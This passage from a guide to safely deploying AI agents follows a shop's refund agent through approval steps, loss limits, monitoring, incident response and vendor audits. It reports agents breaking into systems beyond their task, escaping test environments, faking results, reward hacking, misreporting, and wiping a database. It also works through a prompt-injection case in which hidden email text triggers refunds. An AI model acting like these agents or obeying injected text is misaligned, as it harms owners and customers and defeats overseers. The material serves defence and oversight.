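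A laboratory and its contractor should agree in writing on which systems are in scope, who controls the network, who watches the runs and who can stop them. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching web address at any time.

Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to write limits as instructions. Telling a model that it has no internet access can mislead it if it does have access, whereas telling it not to use the internet remains clear. The network still has to enforce the limit, because a prompt can't block access.

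When a test goes wrong, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations into the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the runs without incidents.

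### Decisions that changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

Those decisions followed an attack, but Anthropic had already changed its plans earlier in the year, during training. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and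 stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### What an ordinary company can use

Unlike the models in these tests, the kitchen shop's refund agent uses a released model with the developer's safeguards in place, has only a few narrow tools and never gets a task that involves hacking. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. The shop doesn't need capability thresholds, a second sandbox or a security team on duty all night.

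But the trouble at OpenAI started with a spreadsheet task, not a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent in training needed files it couldn't open for the task, and it tried to break through an internal service to get them. An office agent can easily face a similar problem. The shop should therefore include tasks with no permitted solution in its tests, such as a refund request for an order that doesn't exist. The agent passes if it stops and gives the ticket to a person.

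The shop should also clear the agent's memory, files and test accounts after each run. Otherwise, something left by one run could influence the next, as happened at AISI, and the shop's 300 attacks would no longer be independent trials.

Invented names need checking too. An email address made up for a test customer might belong to a real person, who would receive the agent's replies if the test mail server were set up wrongly. The shop could avoid this by registering a domain and giving every test customer an address there. The addresses would look realistic, and any stray message would go to the shop.

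If the shop hires a specialist to attack the agent, the shop's engineers should watch the specialist confirm that the test credentials fail on the live payment service, because a contract that makes the specialist responsible for checking doesn't prove that the connection is closed. The shop can use a simpler stopping rule than OpenAI's. Anyone who sees the agent contact an unexpected system should stop the test at once, since a false alarm would take up only a few hours of the shop's time.

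Somebody else's test could also reach the shop's systems. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Strong passwords, a login on every internal page and someone who reads the access logs would help protect the shop from stray test agents and ordinary thieves.

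## Deploying: widening access in steps

Once the refund agent has passed the release gate, it can start handling live email with very little access. The shop then widens that access in steps, an approach called graduated autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise operators to reduce access again after failures.

The launch settings in the plan's permission table are the third step below. Two shorter steps come first, so that the agent receives real customers' emails before it has a payment credential.

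| Step | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | Reads copies of emails with the order details attached, and proposes decisions that no customer sees | At most ten wrong decisions on 200 tickets | The same mistake several times: back to building |
| 2. Read-only access | Looks up live orders and drafts replies for staff to send | Two weeks with no attempt to open another customer's records | An unexplained lookup: back to step 1 |
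| 3. Narrow write access with approval | Pays refunds up to £50 and sends replies, once an employee approves each one | 500 refund requests, none unjustified, from reviewers who catch planted errors | A payment outside the limits: engineers cancel the credential and the agent goes back to testing |
| 4. Wider autonomy | Pays refunds up to £50 alone, starting with one claim in ten | A fresh review every six months | Two unjustified refunds in a quarter: back to step 3. A new model: back to testing |

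In the first step, employees should decide each ticket before they see the agent's proposal. If they read the proposal first, they may simply agree with it, and the agent will look more accurate than it is.

The figure of 500 depends on how much the last step saves. Letting the agent pay refunds alone saves 50 minutes of an employee's time a day, or £12.50 at £15 an hour. One extra unjustified £38 refund every three days would cancel that saving. With 50 claims a day, the break-even rate is about one unjustified refund in 150 claims. If 500 requests in a row lead to none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.6%, just under break-even. Collecting 500 requests takes at least ten working days. Most of those customers will be honest, so the result measures the agent's ordinary mistakes. For evidence about attacks, the shop still relies on the 300 it tried before release, in tests where no employee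 approved refunds.

A company can also limit how many customers the agent serves. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a planned four-week rollout of its own support agent. In the first week, only 10% of logged-in users could reach the agent, and staff read the resulting conversations, which numbered fewer than 150. The agent once recommended a competitor's product. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a question about connecting Microsoft Teams. A few weeks later the chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative, and rapid changes replaced the gradual rollout. Salesforce, which sells the agent, considers this a success. The agent mostly answered questions, so its mistakes did less harm than wrong payments would. The shop's managers could face the same impatience, so they have good reason to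 write down the conditions for every step before the first one begins.

### Choosing what a person approves

The shop's planners have already chosen which actions need approval. Leaving that choice to whoever supervises the agent can work badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The paper's totals imply that about 60% of the unwanted actions went through in this group, compared with about 40% among people who reviewed each action individually.

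The shop should therefore build its strictest rules into the tools. If the agent has no tool for changing an email address, nobody can talk an employee into approving that change.

### What the reviewer sees

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests to judge, half of which broke the user's instructions. In their main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

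| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts as the log, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

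Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen's advantage over the log could be chance, because the interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 percentage points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with that screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. An employee who sees one bad refund in a hundred has less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees one in two.

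For the cracked kettle, the shop's screen could state the effect in plain words: "Pays £38 to the card used for order 4417. This customer has had two other refunds this month. You can't reverse this payment." The payment service should supply those facts instead of the agent, because an email might have misled the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action.

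### When approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users review them carelessly. Better evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

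Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain why they did worse after more requests. The automatic reviewer also let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Johann Rehberger defeated auto mode with a web page. The reviewer could serve as a second check on refunds, but the shop would be unwise to rely on it alone.

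If the shop gets 50 refund claims a day, a single reviewer would have to handle 50 requests by closing time. Two employees could share the work, but reducing the number of requests would help more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier between automatic action and full approval, in which the system notifies a person and gives them a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The shop could hold small refunds for an hour to give staff more time to cancel them, but this only helps while someone is at work to read the notifications.

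*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses another option, approving a whole plan once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. They may read plans more closely than single requests, or they may just want the code written differently. For refunds, the plan is nearly the same every time, but the reviewer needs to check the particular claim.

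People who get too many approval requests may turn them off. Among 290 reports about agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted 80 in which automatic approval contributed to the problem and 31 in which approval screens gave too little information, such as a command without its effect.

Careless approval also makes the evidence for the next step unreliable. A tutorial from Langfuse, which makes monitoring tools, treats a support agent as ready to face customers once staff send most of its drafts unchanged. But staff also send drafts unchanged when they have stopped reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. To check whether staff are reviewing requests carefully, the shop can plant 20 unjustified refund requests in the queue over two weeks, set up so that approving one moves no money. Staff should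 know that requests will be planted, but not when. If they miss more than one or two, a second person should recheck all 500 real requests before the shop counts them as evidence.

### The most the shop could lose

Since reviewers miss things, the payment service's limits should keep losses affordable even with no reviewer. Suppose the service allows £50 per refund and 40 refunds an hour, and six hours pass before someone detects a problem and stops payments. The most the shop can lose through refunds is:

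£50 × 40 × 6 = £12,000

The next table changes one part of this at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Most the shop can lose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No hourly limit | £200,000, if all 4,000 recent orders qualify | |
| £25 per refund | £6,000 | An employee has to handle the £38 kettle |
| 10 refunds an hour | £3,000 | Some customers wait after a bad delivery |
| Payments stop within one hour | £2,000 | Someone has to respond to alerts quickly |
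| £2,500 a day in total | £2,500, or £5,000 if the six hours cross midnight | Staff pay the rest on exceptional days |
| 10 refunds an hour, and payments stop within one hour | £500 | Both of the drawbacks above |

The hourly limit is the easiest to tighten. Fifty claims a day is about six an hour, so the agent never needs a limit of 40. A lower limit also works overnight, when faster detection would mean paying someone to be on call.

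How the service counts refunds can undo a limit. If its counter resets at the start of each clock hour, a six-hour period beginning at 9:30 overlaps seven clock hours, so the agent could pay 280 refunds, or £14,000. A rolling count of the last 60 minutes avoids this. The service also needs one count for the whole agent, because an attacker could get around a per-conversation limit by starting more conversations.

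The shop would lose thousands only if the payment service's ownership check failed or many customers used the same trick, perhaps after someone posted it online.

The £12,000 also leaves out every harm except refunds. If the agent sent out customers' addresses, the shop could not get them back by stopping payments. A separate limit of 30 account lookups an hour would cap the exposure at 180 customers in six hours, though even one leaked address could be serious for the person who lives there. The figure also excludes false promises in replies, valid claims the agent refused, and the time employees spend sorting out both.

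### Network limits, isolation and safe defaults

The sandbox from the building stage already limits which services the agent can reach. The mail server can also strip images and links from the agent's replies, which would block the kind of route EchoLeak used.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating high-risk agents. If the shop later adds a marketing agent, it shouldn't share memory or credentials with the refund agent. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in a complaint could end up in a newsletter. The marketing agent might still need to know that a customer has had a refund, and the refund agent can send a fixed code for that, with none of the customer's text. The Directorate also advises giving agents no write access to log storage, so that a hijacked agent can't hide what it did.

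Safe defaults determine what happens when something breaks or nobody answers. If the payment service can't read its hourly count, it should refuse refunds until it can, though the agent can still draft replies. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar default. When it runs unattended with no permission mode set, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has already provided for it, for instance with a rule.

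### Rollback

The shop also needs a way to return to a version of the agent that worked. It should store each release's model version, instructions, tools and settings together, because running old instructions on a new model creates an agent that nobody has tested. It should also back up the agent's memory separately, because if it restores only the software, the old version will read the notes the faulty one left.

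The first launch has no earlier version to return to, so rolling back means employees answer the emails themselves. They need to have enough time for this and stay in practice. The team should rehearse the switch before launch, with a refund in progress, and confirm that the customer gets exactly one payment. It should also ask how long the model developer will keep the older model available.

Rollback doesn't recover money or unsend an email. It may not recover data either if the agent could damage the backups. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds. A five-minute target like the shop's for stopping refunds would have been far too slow to prevent that.

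### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The joint guidance recommends limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many organisations already use them beyond those limits. The guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The kitchen shop would also break this rule at step two, because order records contain home addresses.

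In a statement after the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave slightly different advice, telling organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. This allows riskier work later, once the organisation has evidence to support it.

Widespread use shows that organisations find agents useful, but it is weak evidence that the agents are safe. An organisation whose agent already does sensitive work can apply the steps in reverse, restoring approvals and tightening limits until it has the missing evidence. Others can follow the cautious advice from the start. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* cites a survey in which 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses reported using AI, though more complex uses, such as agents, were still uncommon.

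The British cyber security centre offers a more practical test. An agent isn't ready if the organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, according to guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The shop could meet this test if its agent's refunds were capped at £50, but not if they had no limit.

### How Anthropic released Claude in Chrome

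Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets a model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the customer's logins. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes the first stages of its release.

| Date | Who could use it | Limits and controls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | No financial, adult or pirated-content sites; confirmation for high-risk actions |
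| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Still a test version |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Company administrators can allow or block sites |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | A classifier checks each action, and users no longer have to approve every one |

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In an experimental autonomous mode that pilot users could turn on, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups and advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. It wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

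Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, on a newer test with stronger attacks, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic made autonomous action standard only after attack rates had fallen close to zero, which is consistent with graduated autonomy. It gave access to more users much earlier. When every paying customer gained access in December 2025, the defences were probably still weak against skilled attackers, although the 16.7% comes from a test Anthropic developed later. Neither announcement gives a numerical threshold for moving to the next stage or a result that would have led Anthropic to reverse one, so customers can't tell whether it based the timing on the evidence.

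## Operating: monitoring, changes, incidents and retirement

Once the refund agent is in service, its model, tools and data keep changing, and so do the emails it reads. The shop has to watch what the agent does, retest it after changes, stop it when something goes wrong and eventually retire it.

### What to record

The engineers set up the logs before launch, and each refund has an entry that records the tool call, the checks and the payment. The shop also needs records of events that never led to a refund.

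| Record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The email, memory notes and tool results that went into the prompt | Where an injected instruction came from |
| Tool calls | A refund request for £38 on order 4417 | What the model tried to do |
| Refusals | An employee rejects a draft reply, or the agent declines a claim | A customer who keeps rewording the same claim |
| Failed attempts | The payment service rejects a refund on a stranger's order | An attack that hasn't worked yet |
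| Permission changes | An engineer raises the refund limit to £80 | Access that grew without a retest |

The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to review blocked and rejected actions first, and to audit changes in identity and privilege regularly. It also warns that agents' logs can become huge and repetitive. The shop can save space by storing the agent's standing instructions once and putting only their version number in each log entry. The emails contain personal data, so the shop might delete their full text after 90 days, though it would then struggle to trace an attack it discovered after that.

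### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore the deleted database, and the refund agent's notes are no more reliable. A note such as "Customer mistyped the order number; corrected it" may be true, or the agent may have written it because it followed instructions injected through an email.

The Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs. At the shop, the payment service and the mail server each keep their own record. If the agent's note mentions one refund and the payment service lists two, someone should investigate. The Directorate also recommends having a person approve any request to delete logs.

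Independent logs have limits too. A thief who uses the agent's credential appears in them as the agent. If the courier runs the parcel-tracking tool, the shop can record the requests it sent to the courier's server but not what the server did with them.

### Rules and behavioural baselines

A rule describes something that should rarely or never happen, such as a request to refund a different card or three rejected order numbers from one ticket. Rules are easy to understand, but they catch only what someone thought of in advance. A behavioural baseline is a measure of what the agent normally does, and a program raises an alert when the agent's behaviour differs too much from it.

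Suppose the agent normally pays 70% of refund claims and passes the rest to a person. After each batch of 20 claims, a program raises an alert if the agent paid at least 19. If the claims are independent, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary batch is:

20 × 0.7¹⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0076

At 50 claims a day, this produces a false alarm about every 52 days. If a third of customers start using a trick that always gets a refund, the share of paid claims rises only to 80%, so the alert takes nearly six days on average. Lowering the threshold to 18 cuts the wait to about two days but produces a false alarm every 11 days.

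A rise in claims above the baseline may not be an attack, since a faulty batch of kettles would also raise the number of honest claims. If the shop calculated the baseline during an attack, the attack would look normal.

The Directorate suggests that alerts can automatically pause an agent or restrict its permissions. The shop could have alerts from its strictest rules pause refunds at once, and send the noisier baseline alerts to a person first.

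### A detection at the shop

Suppose the agent now pays all refunds up to £50 on its own. At 9:40, it receives an email about a broken toaster. The email contains hidden instructions for the model to refund order 5102 and then the orders after it.

The model requests a refund on order 5102, and the payment service rejects it because the order belongs to someone else. One rejection could come from a typing mistake, so nothing else happens. The model then tries 5103 and 5104. The third rejection triggers a rule, and at 9:41 the controlling program pauses refunds and alerts the employee on duty.

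The employee ignores the agent's note about a mistyped number and reads the stored email. A search turns up the hidden phrase in two of Monday's tickets. The senders had only asked where their parcels were, but the phrase made the model treat their messages as damage reports. The agent refunded them £38 and £44 for their own orders, and both refunds passed every check in the payment service.

The shop had therefore lost £82 before Tuesday, and it found out only because it had logged three refunds that never happened. A more careful attacker would have reworded the hidden text each time, so the employee should also look for tickets that the agent treated as damage claims even though they didn't mention damage.

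### Changes that should trigger a retest

| Change | Example at the shop | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer replaces the model with a newer one | The new model obeys injections that the old one resisted | The full release gate |
| Tool | The agent can now issue gift vouchers | Vouchers pay out money outside the refund limits | Direct requests around the new tool's limits, and attacks that aim for vouchers |
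| Data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | More strangers can write into the prompt | Injections in reviews |
| Instruction | "Be generous to regular customers" | An attacker only has to claim to be one | Stored attacks and ordinary tickets |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from £50 to £80 | Each successful attack costs more | Requests around the new limit, and whether the old pass mark is still strict enough |

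The shop won't make all of these changes itself, so it needs ways to notice them. It can ask the model developer for a model version that won't change, and log which version answers each request. The tracking tool can reject any field that wasn't in the approved format, which would catch a comment box added by the courier. Every night, a program can compare the agent's actual permissions with the approved list.

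An organization should also retest an agent after an incident, even if the agent hasn't changed, because the incident has revealed an attack that works.

### Choosing the regression set

A regression set is a fixed collection of tests that a team reruns after each change to check that the agent still passes them. The shop's set should include every forbidden payment request, at least one attack for each row of the threat table, every attack that has worked, and some ordinary and awkward tickets.

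Testing the forbidden payment requests takes few runs, but testing attacks on the model takes many. If a new model raises an attack's success rate to 10%, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of showing at least one success, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Running 60 attacks 30 times each makes 1,800 runs, which would take an hour and a half at a minute per run and 20 runs at a time.

For ordinary tickets, the team should look at which results changed as well as the total. Suppose a new model gets eight tickets wrong that the old one got right, and gets two right that the old one got wrong. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The split alone isn't strong evidence that the new model is worse, but reading the eight tickets might reveal that they all involve customers with two orders.

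A regression set also loses value as engineers repair the faults it reveals, because they may fix only those particular cases. The security team can keep a fifth of the attacks hidden from the engineers and replace some of them every few months. It should never drop a test for a failure that would do serious damage just because the agent has passed it for a year.

### New tests from production traces

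A production trace is the complete record of one piece of live work, from the customer's email to the payment and reply. The traces most useful for writing new tests usually involve rejected payments, rejected drafts, reopened tickets or complaints.

The team also needs to review a random sample of tickets that raised no alarm, because alerts only catch problems that someone wrote a rule for. If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong in a way that no rule catches, reviewing 50 tickets a week gives a 39% chance of seeing at least one of these errors in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks.

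To turn Monday's £38 refund into a test, the team would:

1. Replace the customer's name, address and order details, but keep the hidden text and its formatting exactly.
2. Recreate the orders, memory notes and tool results that the agent saw.
3. Write the expected result as a check on the payment record: no refund for a customer who only asked where a parcel was.
4. Run the test on the faulty version to confirm that the attack still works there.
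5. Add versions with different wording, so that engineers can't pass the test by blocking one phrase.

Step 4 is easy to skip. If the attack fails on the faulty version, the team has probably lost some detail that made it work, so a pass on the repaired version would not show that the repair worked. The team should also treat the stored emails as dangerous, since an engineer could paste one into a coding agent, which could then follow the same instruction.

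### The incident procedure

The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to develop and test a procedure for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise, but it doesn't list the steps in order. A sensible order for the shop is:

1. **Stop the agent.** The employee on duty pauses the controlling program and any scheduled runs, and notes refunds that are still in progress. Staff take over the inbox.
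2. **Revoke its credentials.** Engineers cancel them at the payment service, the order database and the mail server. They also withdraw the issuing program's right to create new ones. Pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied a credential.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Engineers copy the logs, the agent's memory, its exact version and the malicious emails to storage that the agent can't reach. They do this before any clean-up or restart, which could destroy evidence.
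4. **Find affected systems and other agents.** The security team lists everything the credentials opened and every place where the agent left text. Another agent may have read that text, or may use the same vulnerable tool.
5. **Notify.** The shop tells the agent's vendor, any customers whose data leaked and any outside organisation that the agent reached. Data-protection law may set a deadline for telling the regulator.
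6. **Repair.** Engineers fix the cause, not just the wording of one email.
7. **Retest.** The team adds the attack to the regression set, runs the release gate again and returns the agent to a lower step of autonomy.

If nobody can reach the controlling program, engineers should revoke the credentials first. Some steps can overlap, so the shop should send the first notice as soon as it knows whom the incident affects, even if the investigation will take weeks. An early notice may contain mistakes that need correcting, but it lets the recipients protect themselves.

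For the repair, the Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which traces an incident to causes across the whole system. An engineer who looks only at the model would ask why it treated the hidden text as true. Using CAST, the engineer would also ask why the payment service could pay a damage claim with no evidence of damage. The shop might then require a photograph, although this will annoy some honest customers and a determined fraudster could fake one.

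### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to Services Australia's portal. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

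| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff found the email in a daily check |
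| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach |

Services Australia confirmed the flaw 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency, which confirmed the flaw five days later. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay. The second was a failure to notify, since OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

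Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but almost 36 hours passed before anyone there noticed OpenAI's email. Officials such as the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The agency had not detected the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

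OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government also believes the agent reached no personal data, and that the statistics it copied were aggregated. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models live during tests, and that an alarm had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is OpenAI's own account of one case.

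On 10 November, Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he plans to require AI companies to report such incidents and to create a regulator that can impose penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, companies largely decide for themselves whether to notify. The review had only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendation. The blog adds that the government withheld the review's findings, so the public still doesn't know why Services Australia missed the break-in.

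The kitchen shop could be on either side of such an incident. It should publish an address for security reports and forward messages sent there to the phone of whoever is on duty. If its own agent enters another organisation's system, the shop should call that organisation as well as email it.

### How common incidents and unknown agents are

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published the results of two surveys of IT and security professionals in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*.

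| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Zenity, which sells security for AI agents | Token Security, which sells identity security for agents |
| Responses | 445 | 418 |
| Dates | September and November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Had an agent-related incident in the past year | 47% | 65% |
| Agents outside their limits or unknown to the organisation | 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions | 82% found previously unknown agents in the past year |

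Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The rise from 47% to 65% doesn't show that incidents became more common over the winter, because the respondents and questions differed. Neither announcement defines "incident", so the term could cover anything from a stolen database to a reply sent to the wrong customer.

53% of respondents reported that their agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said their agents never do. The other 39% may not have known. Zenity's chief executive described permission violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which seems to count everyone except the 8%.

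The 82% figure is also hard to interpret, because an organisation that searches carefully will find more unknown agents, and some of the 18% that found none may never have looked. Yet 68% of respondents in the same survey were confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of all respondents must have been confident and found an agent they hadn't known about.

Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, while 64% of organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey had some process for assessing AI tools before deployment. The surveys covered different people, and having a formal process is a stricter standard than having any process. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that testing before release is the stage organisations miss most often, since proper retirement may be rarer.

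### Inventory and retirement

An inventory should list every agent with its owner, purpose, version, tools, data sources, credentials and next review date. The Directorate advises regularly comparing this inventory with the agents that are running. The shop can look for unlisted agents in its bills for model use, in the list of outside applications that employees have connected to their mailboxes, and in the payment service's list of active credentials. In the Token Security survey, respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). A small shop could do this check in an hour each month, though the check would miss an agent that an employee runs through a personal account.

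Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a new product in March. The engineers switch off the old controlling program and send the emails to the new agent. But the issuing program still has permission to create refund credentials, and its own key has no expiry date. In November, a thief finds that key in an old backup and can use it to keep creating refund credentials. Nobody is watching the old agent because the shop thinks it has retired it.

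The Cloud Security Alliance calls this kind of lingering access "retirement debt". To avoid it, the shop should cancel every credential at the service that accepts it, then try each one to confirm that it fails. It should also delete scheduled runs, remove the old agent from other agents' lists of trusted senders, and dispose of its memory. After retiring the agent, the shop should keep the logs for as long as it might have to investigate a refund. Any attempt to use the retired identity should raise an immediate alert, because that identity no longer has a legitimate use.

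### Actions that monitoring can't undo

The Directorate warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. If an attack needs a hundred refunds to do serious damage, an alert after the third can prevent most of that damage. But an alert is too late for an email the agent has already sent, and it may come too late when damage happens quickly, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

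Many organisations rely on responses that come too late to prevent harm. When an agent exceeds its scope, 24% of respondents in the Token Security survey log the action, and only 11% block it automatically. Another 38% require a person's approval, which can prevent harm if the agent has to wait for it before acting. In the Zenity survey, detection and response took hours or days.

Such actions have to be checked before they take effect. At the shop, a program could inspect each reply before the mail server sends it, and hold any that contains an address other than the recipient's. If it wrongly held 1% of 200 replies a day, an employee would have two extra messages to check. It would miss an address that the model had disguised, for example by spelling it backwards. The limit on which accounts the agent can read is still the shop's stronger protection.

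## Checking an agent that someone else built

If the kitchen shop buys its refund agent, the vendor does most of the planning, building and testing where the shop can't see it. The shop has to judge that work from documents and test whatever the documents don't cover. An auditor who reviews the agent later needs the same evidence.

### What to ask for at each stage

| Stage | Ask for | A good one contains | Signs that it is empty |
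|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The threat model | Each route from outside text to a tool, the limit on that route, and the risk that remains | It discusses prompt injection in general and never mentions refunds |
| Build | A list of components and permissions | The model version, every tool and outside component, what each credential opens, and where each limit is enforced | The only limit on refunds is in the agent's instructions |
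| Test | The test report | The version tested, tools enabled, attacks used, number of attempts, failures and fixes | A percentage with no list of attacks |
| Deploy | The set-up guide | Default settings, safeguards that cost extra, and who sets each limit | It describes safeguards without stating which are switched on |
| Operate | The change policy, incident procedure and a sample log | A notice period for model changes, a deadline for reporting incidents, and one action recorded from start to finish | "We notify customers promptly", and no log to show |
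| Retire | The exit procedure | Every credential to cancel, and what happens to memory and logs | It covers the final invoice and nothing else |

An auditor can check whether these documents fit together by following one risk through them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, uses the example of an unauthorised refund in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. The auditor would look for the settings that restrict the refund tool, the transaction limit, the records of tool calls, and a test in which someone tried to break the limits. A final record would give the findings, repairs, remaining risk and conditions of approval. If the threat model sets a £50 limit but nobody tested a £51 refund, the auditor has found a gap.

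Auditors also need to check repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells them to confirm that the provider verified its fixes after deploying them. An auditor could pick one failure from the test report, find its fix, and check that the version now in service includes it.

### Reading a test report

Suppose the vendor reports that its agent "blocked 99.2% of 2,500 attacks", which means 20 succeeded. The shop can't interpret this figure without the rest of the report.

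- **Version tested.** If the vendor ran the test in March and changed the model in June, the result describes a product that it no longer sells.
- **Tools enabled.** With the refund tool switched off, no attack could have produced a refund.
- **Attacks used.** The report should describe the different attacks and state whether the testers revised the ones that failed.
- **Number of attempts.** The 2,500 attempts might be 25 attacks tried 100 times each. If all 20 successes came from one attack, that attack works a fifth of the time, and an attacker can simply repeat it.
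- **Failures.** Twenty rude replies are a nuisance, but twenty refunds on strangers' orders should stop the purchase.
- **Fixes.** The vendor should explain what it changed and show that new attacks of the same kind now fail.

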